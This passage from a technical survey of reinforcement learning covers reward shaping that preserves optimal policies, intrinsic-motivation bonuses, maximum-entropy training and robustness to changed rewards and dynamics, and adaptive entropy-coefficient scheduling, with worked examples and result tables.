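Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the agent gains nothing by going in circles. Suppose state A has potential 0 and state B has potential 1, with γ = 0.99. The agent receives 0.99 for going from A to B and −1 for going back. Discounting the −1 by one step makes it −0.99, so the round trip adds up to zero.

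The agent's actions do not affect the starting potential Φ(s₀), but they do affect the final term, because the agent influences when and where the episode ends. If Φ were 1 in every state including the last, each step would add a reward of γ − 1, or −0.01 when γ = 0.99, and the agent would have a reason to finish early. Grześ (2017) fixed this by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode. The total shaping reward is then −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so the ranking of policies is the same as for the task alone.

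This guarantee concerns exact returns, so learning may still be slow and a half-trained agent may still behave badly. A good potential guides the agent towards the goal from the start, but a poor one misleads it until it has learned that the extra rewards cancel.

### Paying the bonus back

Count and RND bonuses do not fit this formula directly, since they depend on the agent's history and not just on its current state. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extended it with a method they call PBIM. The agent receives its bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on as usual until the last step, when it has to repay them all:

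F′_N₋₁ = −Σₙ γⁿ⁺¹⁻ᴺ Fₙ, with n running from 0 to N − 2

Suppose an episode has three steps, with bonuses of 0.5 and 0.3 on the first two and γ = 0.99. The amount subtracted on the third step is 0.5/0.99² + 0.3/0.99, or 0.813. Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonuses and the deduction are both 0.797, so they cancel. The proof requires that a bonus never depends on later actions. Bonuses based on counts, prediction errors or RND meet this condition, but a bonus for how much control the agent will have over its future does not.

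Once an agent has fully learned that it must repay the bonus at the end of an episode, it has no reason to seek novelty, so the bonus aids exploration only while the agent's value estimates are still wrong. An agent that learns about the repayment too early stops exploring before it has found the goal, while one that learns too slowly may associate the end of an episode, where the goal often lies, with heavy losses. A normalised version of PBIM reduces the second problem by subtracting the average bonus at every step before the last.

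The later paper by Forbes and colleagues extends the method to generalised reward matching (GRM), in which the designer chooses when to subtract each bonus. The version they tested subtracts each bonus D steps after the agent receives it, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. With D = 0, the subtraction is immediate and the bonus disappears. With D longer than the episode, the method is PBIM. The results below show the average number of steps per episode on the 8×8 DoorKey task after training, with episodes stopped at 640 steps.

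| Method | β = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | β = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | β = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Ordinary count bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM, not normalised | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

All the PBIM and GRM variants in the table have the same guarantee, but one failed completely at the two harder settings and another remained about 15 steps slower than the best. The delay D affects performance in practice even though it doesn't change the optimum. With D = 10, the agent kept most of the benefit of exploring without the detours. The results appear to come from one training run per setting, so small differences between rows mean little.

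On the cliff grid, where the bonus served no purpose, only the two GRM versions with D = 1 matched the no-bonus agent in every run. Repayment can limit the damage from a useless bonus.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues then tested GRM on their grid tasks and found mixed effects. On the task with red and blue doors, it cut the divergence of the entropy-bonus agent from 0.99 to 0.55, and the agent learned to open both doors. On an empty grid, it raised the divergence of the count-bonus agent from 0.42 to 0.79. It delayed success on the small DoorKey task. On the large DoorKey task, it raised the count-bonus agent's successful runs from four to six. They conclude that a theoretical guarantee may have no visible effect in a training run of ordinary length.

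### Making task return a constraint

Instead of changing when the bonus arrives, a designer can limit how much task reward the agent may give up for it. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, proposed an algorithm called EIPO that trains two policies. One, π, learns from task reward plus bonus. The other, π_E, learns from task reward alone and provides the standard of comparison. In simplified notation, the objective is

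J_task(π) + J_bonus(π) + λ [ J_task(π) − J_task(π_E) ]

where each J is an expected return. A larger λ makes a shortfall in task return more costly. The algorithm alternates between improving π, using data that π_E collects, and improving π_E, using data that π collects. It adjusts λ as training proceeds, so the bonus matters more when exploration helps the task and less when it does not.

If π_E is already the best policy for the task, a strictly enforced constraint prevents π from sacrificing task reward. Before that point, the constraint only keeps π from doing worse than π_E. In a game where neither policy has yet found a reward, both have a task return of zero, so the constraint holds however π behaves, including when it watches a television. This freedom is useful for exploration, but it means the method does not itself separate useful novelty from noise.

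Forbes and colleagues point out that adjusting the weight this way is not generally guaranteed to preserve the set of optimal policies. EIPO also needs a second policy, more settings to tune and extra optimisation steps, and it collects part of its experience with a policy that receives no exploration bonus.

### Bonuses that vanish as uncertainty falls

An information-gain bonus pays the agent for what an observation teaches it about how the environment works. An agent can estimate this with an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data. For a state and an action, the expected gain is

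H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

where H is entropy. Suppose the next observation is the result of a coin toss. If every model predicts heads with probability 0.5, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats and so does each model's own, which gives a bonus of zero. If half the models are certain of heads and half are certain of tails, the average prediction again has an entropy of 0.69, but each model's own has zero, so the bonus is 0.69. The agent ignores a coin it knows to be fair and investigates one that might have two heads. A bonus based only on the entropy of the average prediction would treat the two coins alike.

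In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) proved that information gain tends to zero as data accumulates, and that the values the agent learns then converge to those of the task alone. They confirmed the first result on a version of Mountain Car with added random noise, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The information-gain bonus fell towards zero, while prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off at higher values.

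They then used the bonuses to plan ahead with a learned model. When the noise varied with the car's position and speed, the information-gain planner solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs, and an entropy-based planner did so in 8. With constant noise, the figures were 17 and 10. A standard PPO agent with the information-gain bonus but no planning made no measurable progress in 1,000 steps under constant noise, so the choice of bonus only partly explains the success.

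The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs can represent the true dynamics, and its result concerns the limit of unlimited data. For one class of smooth problems, Caron and colleagues give a decay rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/ν)), where n is the number of observations, d the number of input dimensions and ν the smoothness of the dynamics. With d = 8 and ν = 2, the exponent is −1/6, so a tenfold drop requires a million times as much data. Choosing observations well may speed up the decay.

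The bonus also rewards learning about parts of the environment that have nothing to do with the task. A robot sent to fetch a cup could spend a long time studying how the curtains move before this stopped earning it a bonus. Caron and colleagues note that the method also requires more computation, since the agent has to maintain its models and simulate many possible futures. They consider this worthwhile when real experience is hard to collect, and suggest simpler bonuses when it is easy to collect.

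## Deterministic policies and what happens to them when the environment changes

If the task reward far outweighs the entropy reward, the agent learns a nearly deterministic policy. This is usually what the designer wants when the task never changes. But if the environment changes later, the policy may stop working, or a better one may become available that the agent never tries.

### How rarely the agent tries the other action

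Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. At α = 0.2, choosing evenly between them would earn an entropy reward of 0.2 × ln 2, or 0.14, but would cost 0.5 in task reward. The soft-optimal policy therefore picks the worse action with a probability of only 1/(1 + exp(1/α)), about once in 150 steps. Because of the exponential, a small cut in α makes the wait much longer:

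| α | Average wait for the worse action | Time at 20 decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 steps | 0.2 seconds |
| 0.2 | 149 steps | 7 seconds |
| 0.1 | 22,000 steps | 18 minutes |
| 0.05 | 485 million steps | 9 months |

The wait depends only on the ratio of the reward gap to α, so a gap of 4 at α = 0.2 also gives 485 million steps. A single coefficient can therefore leave the agent exploring in a state where the gap is small and almost deterministic in one where it is large.

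Suppose the environment changes and the neglected action becomes worth 2. The familiar action still earns 1, so the agent can't detect the change until it happens to try the other action. One trial may not be enough to make it switch. If each trial moves the agent's estimate a tenth of the way towards the new reward, the first raises it from 0 to 0.2. At α = 0.05, the agent then takes 9 million steps on average to try the action a second time, and another 240,000 to try it a third.

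The agent adapts much faster when its familiar action gets worse. If that action's reward drops from 1 to 0, the agent gets the lower reward at every step. Its estimates for the two actions converge, and it soon tries both about equally often.

Recovery is also harder if the new solution takes several unfamiliar actions in a row. At α = 0.2, a sequence of three actions, each estimated to be worse than the alternative by 1, occurs about once in 3.3 million attempts. These figures assume that the agent explores only by sampling from its policy. An agent that also picks an action uniformly at random on 1% of steps would try the neglected action at least once every 200 steps on average, whatever the value of α.

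### Surviving a change and recovering from one

Robustness is the ability of a fixed policy to keep working after the environment changes, while adaptation is the ability to learn a new solution after the old one fails. An agent can have one ability without the other. A robot that always walks well away from a ledge can survive a gust of wind even if its policy is deterministic. A stochastic policy that has stopped learning may get past some obstacles, but it will never get better at doing so.

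Most experiments on entropy and environmental change test only robustness. Researchers switch learning off, change the environment and measure the return. To test adaptation, they would have to leave learning on and measure how much experience the agent needs to recover.

Randomness can help a fixed policy when the agent cannot see what has changed. Suppose a barrier blocks either the left or the right passage of a building, and the agent has no memory and cannot see the barrier. An agent that always goes left fails every time the barrier is on the left, while one that picks a passage at random on each attempt has a 99.9% chance of getting through within ten attempts. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) cites a general result of this kind: when an agent sees only part of the state, the best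 random policy can outperform the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large margin.

### A game against an adversary who changes the rewards

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, describe maximum-entropy training as a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an adversary who knows that policy replaces the reward r with the worst r̃ from a permitted set. Their first theorem states that the agent's worst-case return equals its maximum-entropy objective, which is task reward plus entropy. Maximising that objective therefore also maximises the worst-case return.

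For a single decision with finitely many actions and α = 1, the permitted set contains every r̃ that satisfies

Σₐ exp( r(a) − r̃(a) ) ≤ 1

The worst-case reward for a policy π is r̃(a) = r(a) − log π(a), which adds the least to the actions the agent takes most often. The average of −log π(a) over the agent's actions is the policy's entropy, so the worst-case return is the expected task reward plus entropy.

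Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this with a two-armed bandit, a choice between one arm that pays 2 and another that pays 1. The numbers for three policies are easy to calculate:

| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first arm | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| First arm 73% of the time | 1.73 | 0.58 | 2.31 |
| Each arm half the time | 1.50 | 0.69 | 2.19 |

The second policy is the soft-optimal one, and it has the best worst-case reward. The adversary responds to it by setting the reward of both arms to 2.31, so the agent gains nothing by switching arms. In tasks with many steps, the adversary's limit is an average over the states the agent visits, so it can make a large change in a few states or small changes in many.

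### Why these worst cases look too good

No term in the sum can exceed 1, so the adversary can only raise a reward. The worst-case returns in the table are therefore at least as high as the ordinary expected rewards. Even the original reward lies outside the set.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, correct this by replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a uniform policy. The two differ by the constant α log|A|, so when episodes cannot end early the best policy is the same, but the permitted set becomes

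(1/|A|) Σₐ exp( (r(a) − r̃(a)) / α ) ≤ 1

The adversary can now lower some rewards if it raises others. Against the soft-optimal policy in the bandit at α = 1, it lowers the first arm's reward from 2 to 1.62 and raises the second's from 1 to 1.62, so the policy's worst-case return is 1.62. A policy that always chooses the first arm has a worst-case return of 1.31.

In this version, the adversary can lower any one reward by at most α log|A|, however much it raises the others. With two actions, this limit is 0.69 at α = 1, 0.14 at α = 0.2 and 0.035 at α = 0.05. When α is small, the guarantee therefore does not cover a large drop in the reward for the agent's preferred action.

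The choice between entropy and KL also explains a disagreement about α. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine conclude that a higher α makes the policy robust to fewer reward functions, while Brekelmans and colleagues find the opposite. Each result is correct for the set of reward functions it covers. A larger entropy bonus raises the return that the theorem guarantees, so fewer reward functions can meet it. The KL penalty adds no such bonus to the guaranteed return, so a higher α lets the adversary choose from more reward functions. The KL version is more useful to a designer who worries about rewards getting worse.

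Brekelmans and colleagues also computed the adversary's reward changes in a grid world where a pill gave a reward of 5 and stepping in water gave a reward of −1. Next to the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for moving towards the goal and raised the reward for moving towards the water. With strong regularisation, the policy withstood larger changes but had a lower value on the regularised objective. With weak regularisation, it was almost deterministic and withstood only small changes.

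Whether randomness helps against an adversary depends on how the adversary is limited. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, distinguish two cases. If the adversary has one budget for all the actions in a state, the agent can gain by spreading its choices. If the adversary has a separate, fixed budget for each action, it can worsen every action by the full amount at once, and some deterministic policy is then an optimal robust policy.

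### Changes in the dynamics

A change in dynamics, such as a heavier load or a slippery floor, alters where actions lead. Eysenbach and Levine's second theorem covers some of these changes, but it requires a different training reward. If the task reward r is always positive and episodes last T steps, the agent should train on

r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′|s, a)

with the usual entropy reward on top. The logarithm makes this reward pessimistic. Going from a reward of 1 to 10 adds 2.3 to log r, while going from 1 to 0.01 subtracts 4.6, so the agent has a strong reason to avoid very poor outcomes. The second term is the randomness of the next state. It is a constant if the environment is equally noisy everywhere, and the designer can then ignore it. Otherwise the designer needs a model of the dynamics, and the agent earns extra for seeking unpredictable places, much like the agent in front of the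 noisy television.

The proof turns a change in dynamics into a change in reward:

1. Write the return in the altered environment as an average over episodes from the training environment, with each episode weighted by how much more or less likely it has become.
2. Take logarithms. The weights become a sum of per-step terms, which act like rewards that the adversary controls.
3. Replace the limit on the adversary with a penalty, and show that the worst case adds the entropy of the agent's actions and of the next state.

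The first step is exact, but the second relies on inequalities, so the result is only a lower bound on the worst-case objective. Training raises this bound, but it may be far below what the policy actually achieves. Derman and colleagues call this link between entropy and dynamics weak and note that it applies only to particular sets of changes.

A further result shows that, for finite action sets, the adversary's budget ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy, where T is the number of steps. A policy that averages 0.5 nats of entropy over 50 steps therefore tolerates a budget of at least 25, while the lower bound for a deterministic policy is zero. The result does not apply directly to SAC, whose usual entropy targets are negative.

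The budget also measures change by the ratio of a transition's old probability to its new one. This ratio is infinite if a move that used to be possible becomes impossible, as when a solid wall blocks a route the agent uses. Similarly, the adversary in Eysenbach and Levine's worked example can push the next state to one side only if it also makes the outcome noisier.

Derman and colleagues show what protection against changed dynamics requires in general. Ordinary policy regularisation covers uncertainty about rewards only. To cover uncertain transitions, the penalty must also depend on the value function, because ending up in the wrong state costs more when values differ widely between states. If the possible errors in rewards and transitions lie within balls of radius α_r and α_P, the penalty is

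‖π‖ ( α_r + γ α_P ‖V‖ )

where ‖π‖ is the length of the list of action probabilities. With two actions, this length is 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.71 for an even choice, so the penalty favours randomness most strongly where values are large. On a 5×5 grid, evaluating a policy with this penalty gave the same values as solving the worst-case problem directly, and took 0.02 seconds instead of 54.8.

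### New obstacles, a displaced puck and a moved hole

Eysenbach and Levine then tested trained policies in altered environments, without further learning. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to push a puck to a goal. For the test, they added a barrier of three blocks, each 3 cm wide, between the puck's starting point and the goal. A policy trained with α = 0.01 had learned many routes and often got around the barrier. A policy trained with the same code and α = 0.00001 used one route and almost always hit the barrier.

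In a second test, they displaced the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. Every policy did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest α could cope with large displacements.

The third task was to insert a peg into a hole. For each policy, a search algorithm looked for the displacement of the hole that reduced performance most. Both policies succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and neither succeeded at larger displacements.

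Adding random noise to a deterministic policy did not give the same benefit as maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task, the agent had to pass between costly regions and then cross open ground, where an L-shaped obstacle appeared during testing. The maximum-entropy policy was precise near the costly regions and more random afterwards, and it often got past the obstacle. A deterministic policy with equal noise added everywhere could also get past the obstacle, but it strayed into the costly regions.

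These results support the general idea better than they support the second theorem. The theorem does not cover solid barriers or negative rewards, and the reward listed for the navigation task can be negative. Eysenbach and Levine stress that only relatively large coefficients give robustness. What counts as large depends on the task's rewards. The paper used 0.01 for the puck and 10 for a task in which an arm presses a button.

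They also compared policies under the adversary's worst-case reward, and only the maximum-entropy policy scored well. This is weak evidence of practical robustness, because that reward is, on average, the task reward plus entropy, which is close to what the maximum-entropy agent had trained on.

In tests with changed body masses, maximum-entropy training with a large α did about as well as, or better than, two methods designed for robustness. The robust methods used an older base algorithm, so Eysenbach and Levine also tried improving it. This made little difference except on Hopper, where one of the robust methods became the best at high masses with larger networks.

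### Robustness without the entropy reward

Eysenbach and Levine reduced α almost to zero, which removed entropy from both the value estimates and the policy update. Yu and colleagues removed it only from the value estimates, in a variant of SAC called SACLite. They trained SAC and SACLite on a similar navigation task in an 8×8 arena, where the best possible return was about 10.3 before they added an L-shaped obstacle. With the obstacle, SAC averaged 9.46 over 500 episodes and SACLite 9.68.

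The result suggests that the agent can get round a new obstacle without valuing future entropy, but a difference of about 2% on one task does not establish that SACLite is more robust. Yu and colleagues sampled actions from both policies during the test, so both could try different routes. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that tasks like these require some randomness, but that SACLite's policy-step regularisation can supply it.

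An entropy reward may still help protect a policy against failure when its actions are disturbed. Massiani and colleagues trained agents at several values of α on two standard simulated tasks, Pendulum and Hopper. They tested each policy's mode, its most likely action in each state, while adding random disturbances to the agents' actions. Policies trained with a higher α had lower returns but were better at avoiding failure.

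The tested policies were deterministic, so they could not have benefited from trying different routes. According to Massiani and colleagues, the policies had learned to stay where many actions are safe, even when this reduced their reward. An agent can learn this only if it values the entropy available in later states, which SACLite does not do. Yu and colleagues' obstacle test may not distinguish SACLite from agents that do, because an agent can pass the test by varying its route.

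### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues tested how observation noise affects PPO agents trained on chaotic systems. They trained ten agents at each of five entropy coefficients, then compared each agent's total cost with and without the noise. They found that entropy regularisation was related to robustness to this noise, and linked this relationship to measures of the learned policy's complexity, such as how sharply its action probabilities respond to small changes in the network's weights.

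The study measured robustness as the relative increase in cost. This measure can favour an agent that performs badly to begin with. If noise raises one agent's cost from 100 to 120 and another's from 200 to 220, the increases are 20% and 10%, but the first agent is still much better in the noisy environment. A designer therefore needs to see the absolute costs as well.

Training for less randomness can also improve robustness. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) trains agents to produce action sequences that are easy to predict. These agents withstood noise in their actions and observations better than the baselines. The proposed explanation is that simpler behaviour varies less and is therefore less sensitive to disturbances.

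This result is compatible with the obstacle experiments because the two involve different kinds of change. A steady gait may keep working despite many small errors, but an agent that knows only one route needs another when a barrier blocks it. Low policy entropy therefore does not by itself make a policy fragile.

Designers who know what might change can train for it directly. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, report that policies still often fail when the dynamics differ from those in training. Their method uses an adversarial network to steer simulated episodes towards bad outcomes within a set limit, and trains more often on the simulated environments where the current policy does worst. It outperformed other robust methods, including in conditions outside the training range.

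### Why a nearly deterministic policy is hard to improve

Adaptation depends on learning as well as on trying the right action. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions by a softmax, which turns numerical preferences into probabilities, and picks the neglected action with probability p. If that action becomes better by an amount Δ, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the policy's preference for it is

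p(1 − p)Δ

With Δ = 1, the slope is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.0067 if p is 1 in 149, and about 0.000000002 if p is 1 in 485 million. Even an algorithm that calculated this slope exactly would barely change a nearly deterministic policy at first. The slope of the entropy term also contains the factor p(1 − p), so adding an entropy bonus only after the policy has become nearly deterministic also has little initial effect.

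Ahmed and colleagues observed this flatness in their grid with a good and a poorer reward. At the poorer solution, none of the random changes they tried to the policy's parameters improved the plain objective, but many did when they added an entropy reward or made the policy more random.

They found something similar on Hopper, where they controlled the policy's noise through its standard deviation σ. With no noise, one poor solution looked like a local peak, since the objective curved downwards in about 84% of the directions they sampled. At σ = 1, they could detect almost none of this curvature, and the objective rose all the way along the straight path from the poor solution to a good one. Some other pairs of solutions had no such path, and they found no pair with one on HalfCheetah. On Hopper and Walker, the best learning rate was also ten times higher at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1.

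The environments in these experiments did not change, so the results are only indirect evidence about adaptation. They suggest that a policy which keeps some randomness has more ways to improve when its current solution stops being good enough. Ahmed and colleagues also note that natural-gradient methods, which measure the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's behaviour, handle flat regions well, so a higher α is not the only remedy.

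### Entropy collapse and loss of plasticity

An agent can also recover slowly after a change because of loss of plasticity, which is unrelated to entropy. Its neural network becomes less able to learn from data, even when the data contain the new solution. This can happen when many of the network's internal units always output zero and no longer pass on a learning signal, or when its weights have grown so large that normal updates hardly change its output. In entropy collapse, by contrast, the agent lacks the data it needs, because the policy puts almost all its probability on a few actions and the agent stops collecting data about the others.

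Either problem can occur without the other. In Ahmed and colleagues' grid, plain training sometimes ended at the poorer reward even though the policy was a table of preferences with no hidden layers, so an ageing network cannot explain the failure. An agent may also act almost at random and still fail to learn because its network no longer responds to new data.

A designer can tell whether the old network lacks data or has lost plasticity by training it on data from another agent that has already found the new solution. If the network learns quickly, the main problem was missing data, and more exploration should help. If it learns much more slowly than a newly initialised network does from the same data, it has probably lost plasticity, and a larger entropy bonus will not restore it.

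## Setting the entropy coefficient while the environment keeps changing

Random actions help a learning agent most just after its environment has changed. At other times they mostly lower its reward, so a fixed entropy coefficient has to be a compromise. Suppose again that one action is worth 1 and a second is worth 0, and that the second becomes worth 2 after N steps. If the agent picks the second action with probability p, it loses about Np in reward before the change and about 1/p after it, even if a single trial is enough to make it switch. For N = 10,000, the best compromise is p = 0.01, which requires a coefficient of about 0.22, and the total loss is about 200. An agent that knew when the change came could explore very little before it and choose evenly between the actions after it, and would lose only a step or two of reward.

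SAC's automatic tuning does not solve this, because its entropy target stays fixed and a change in the environment does not necessarily lower the policy's entropy.

### The cost of lagging and the cost of randomness

In *Tracking Drift*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose Adaptive Entropy Scheduling (AES), which raises the coefficient when the environment seems to be changing and lowers it when the environment seems stable. They derive the rule from a simpler problem called online convex optimisation. In each round, a learner assigns probabilities to K options and then sees how its loss depends on each. The best distribution changes over time, and the drift ξ is the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities. For example, if the best distribution changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2), ξ is 0.2.

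Compared with a learner that always used the best distribution, the total extra loss is at most a constant plus, for each round,

C₁ ξ/λ + C₂ λ

where λ is the entropy coefficient and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the cost of lagging behind a moving target, and the second is the cost of acting more randomly than necessary. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best coefficient:

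λ* = √( C₁ξ / C₂ )

The coefficient should therefore double when drift quadruples. With C₁ = C₂ = 1, a low-drift round with ξ = 0.0001 has a best λ of 0.01 and a loss of 0.02, while a high-drift round with ξ = 0.25 has a best λ of 0.5 and a loss of 1. Using the low-drift coefficient in the high-drift round raises the loss to about 25, and using the high-drift coefficient in the low-drift round raises it to about 0.5.

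### An online rule that averages over the whole run

The agent cannot observe ξ, because it does not know the best policy. AES replaces it with a measurable signal ξ̂ and averages the signal over all rounds so far:

λₜ = √(C₁/C₂) × √( (ξ̂₁ + … + ξ̂ₜ) / t )

The signal comes from value-prediction errors, the differences between the value the agent predicted for a state and the reward it then received plus the discounted value of the next state. When the environment changes, old predictions become wrong, so these errors tend to grow. AES uses the 90th percentile of the absolute errors in the current training batch, which takes almost no extra computation.

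Averaging over the whole run makes the rule slow. Suppose the signal equals the true drift, and ten rounds at ξ = 0.25 follow 1,000 rounds at 0.0001. The total drift is 2.6, so the average over 1,010 rounds is 0.0026 and λ rises from 0.01 to only about 0.05, while the ideal is 0.5. The cost formula gives these totals for different ways of setting λ:

| Setting of λ | 1,000 quiet rounds | Ten turbulent rounds | Total |
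|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 20 | 250 | 270 |
| 0.5 throughout | 500 | 10 | 510 |
| 0.05 throughout, close to the best constant | 52 | 51 | 103 |
| Average over the whole run | 20 | 75 | 95 |
| Average over the last 20 rounds | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| Ideal value in each round | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Averaged over the whole run, the online rule does only slightly better here than a well-chosen constant coefficient, and the theory does not guarantee more. Apart from a constant term, the bound for the online rule is 4√(C₁C₂TA), where T is the number of rounds and A is the total of the signal. For the same total drift, the bound for the best constant coefficient chosen in hindsight is half as large.

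The rule also becomes slower to adapt as training goes on. If the same ten turbulent rounds came after 100,000 quiet ones, λ would rise from 0.01 to only 0.011. In the original example, λ would take more than 7,000 further quiet rounds to fall from 0.05 to 0.02, which is still twice the ideal.

A short window avoids both problems because old rounds drop out of it. Wang and colleagues describe smoothing the signal with a window or an exponential moving average, which gives recent values more weight. In their experiments, however, the exponential average keeps 95% of its previous value at each update and serves only to remove spikes. The rule then averages the smoothed signal over the whole run, so the delay remains. In the example, λ is 0.026 after ten turbulent rounds with both averages and would be about 0.32 with the exponential average alone.

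The same delay occurs in a long training run. If the signal doubles halfway through and stays there, λ rises by only about 4% over the next 5% of training. AES also limits λ to between 0.0001 and 1 for SAC, and to at most 0.1 for PPO. With the scale factor of 1 used in the experiments, λ for PPO stays at 0.1 whenever the average signal is 0.01 or higher.

### Gaps between the proof and the algorithm

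In the derivation, the loss from lagging is proportional to ξ/η, where η is the learning rate, because a learner that takes larger steps catches up sooner. Wang and colleagues then set η = cλ, with c a constant, so that a single number controls both the learning rate and the entropy coefficient λ. If the two are set separately, a larger entropy coefficient only makes the bound worse. The learner in this model also sees the loss of every option in every round, including those it rarely picks, so unlike a reinforcement learning agent, it doesn't need to explore to get information.

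The experiments keep each algorithm's original learning rates and change only its entropy coefficient, so the proof does not show that the square-root rule is right in these experiments. There are other reasons to expect more randomness to help after a change. For example, a nearly deterministic policy is very unlikely to try an action it has neglected. But these reasons do not lead to the square-root rule specifically.

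The proof also assumes that the learning rate never falls. Since η = cλ, the entropy coefficient cannot fall either, although the schedule is meant to lower it in quiet periods. The appendix mentions two ways to meet the condition, without working out either for AES. One is to replace λ with its highest value so far. In the example, the ideal coefficient would then stay at 0.5 after the ten turbulent rounds, and every later quiet round would add 0.5 to the total instead of 0.02. The other is to divide training into epochs and restart the schedule in each, but the theorem for the online rule covers a version without restarts.

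The guarantee can still hold when the learning rate falls. In the appendix's decomposition, each fall adds a term equal to the increase in 1/η times the KL divergence between the best distribution and the learner's current one. With c = 1, a fall from 0.5 to 0.01 adds 98 times this divergence. The added term is small if the learner's distribution is already close to the best one and large if it is not, which suggests lowering λ only after the policy has settled.

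To apply the result to reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues bound how far the best policy can move when rewards or dynamics change. If no reward changes by more than Δ and the dynamics stay the same, the absolute changes in the policy's action probabilities in any state add up to at most Δ/(μ(1 − γ)), where μ is a fixed entropy coefficient in the task objective. This bound can be very loose. With Δ = 0.01, μ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, it is 5, although the sum can never exceed 2.

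The theorem also requires that the signal never understate the drift. For this, the appendix proposes measuring prediction errors in simulations with a known amount of drift, fitting an increasing curve from errors to drift, and adding a safety margin. In a new case, the calibrated signal is at least as large as the true drift with a chosen probability, provided that the case resembles the calibration data. The reported schedule skips this calibration and uses the smoothed errors directly, and the main text describes the signal as an alarm rather than an exact estimate of drift.

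### Prediction errors that come from noise

Noise in the environment also increases prediction errors. Suppose an action ends the episode and gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the agent has correctly learned its value of 1. Every prediction is off by exactly 1, however long the agent trains. The 90th percentile of the errors is therefore 1, and AES sets λ to its maximum for SAC even though the environment is not changing.

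If the reward then changes to either 0 or 1, the agent's prediction of 1 is too high by 0.5 on average, with individual errors of −1 and 0. The 90th percentile of the absolute error is still 1, so the signal stays the same despite the change. The average absolute error even falls, from 1 to 0.5. The average signed error does reflect the change, moving from 0 to −0.5.

The same problem arises in prioritised replay, where an agent trains more often on stored experiences with large prediction errors. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) tests a version that uses an estimate of the expected signed error in each state, which averages out randomness in actions, rewards and dynamics. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare the effect of noise to the noisy television problem and prioritise uncertainty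 that more learning can reduce. Their method outperformed a standard baseline on Atari games. Either quantity could replace the raw errors in AES, but neither paper tests an entropy schedule.

Raising λ can also increase the prediction errors that cause the schedule to raise it further. A higher λ makes actions more random, which takes the agent into states it predicts less well. In SAC, it also changes the entropy rewards inside the value targets, a known source of instability. The upper limit on λ prevents runaway growth. In an ablation without the limits, the loss from drift rose from 19% to 26%.

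### What the AES experiments show

Wang and colleagues tested AES with four algorithms: SAC, PPO, soft Q-learning (SQL) and MEow, a newer maximum-entropy method. They used 12 simulated tasks, one with a point moving between goals, five with MuJoCo robots, and six with robots in the Isaac Gym simulator. The changes to the environment were abrupt, linear, periodic or mixed. In the MuJoCo tasks, for example, an abrupt change multiplied body mass by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and joint friction by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. They also trained each algorithm in an unchanging environment for comparison, and averaged all results over five seeds.

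After abrupt changes, agents regained their earlier performance sooner with AES on all 12 tasks and with all four algorithms. Average recovery time fell from 13.96% of training to 7.74% for SAC, from 12.12% to 8.43% for PPO, from 15.73% to 9.73% for SQL and from 11.58% to 6.42% for MEow.

The total scores suggest that adaptation to change explains only part of the gain. The table gives the area under the learning curve for the MuJoCo tasks, relative to SAC without AES in an unchanging environment. The loss is the drop in an algorithm's area under abrupt changes, as a share of its own area in the unchanging environment.

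| Algorithm | No change | Abrupt changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| SAC with AES | 1.24 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| PPO | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| PPO with AES | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| SQL | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| SQL with AES | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| MEow | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| MEow with AES | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

With AES, SAC's score rose by 24% in the environment that never changed. The same percentage gain would have raised its score under abrupt changes from 0.67 to 0.83, but it reached 0.87. AES reduced SAC's loss under periodic and mixed changes, but not under linear ones. PPO's relative loss grew slightly. SQL and MEow are better evidence that AES helps specifically with change, because their scores rose much more under abrupt changes than in the unchanging environment.

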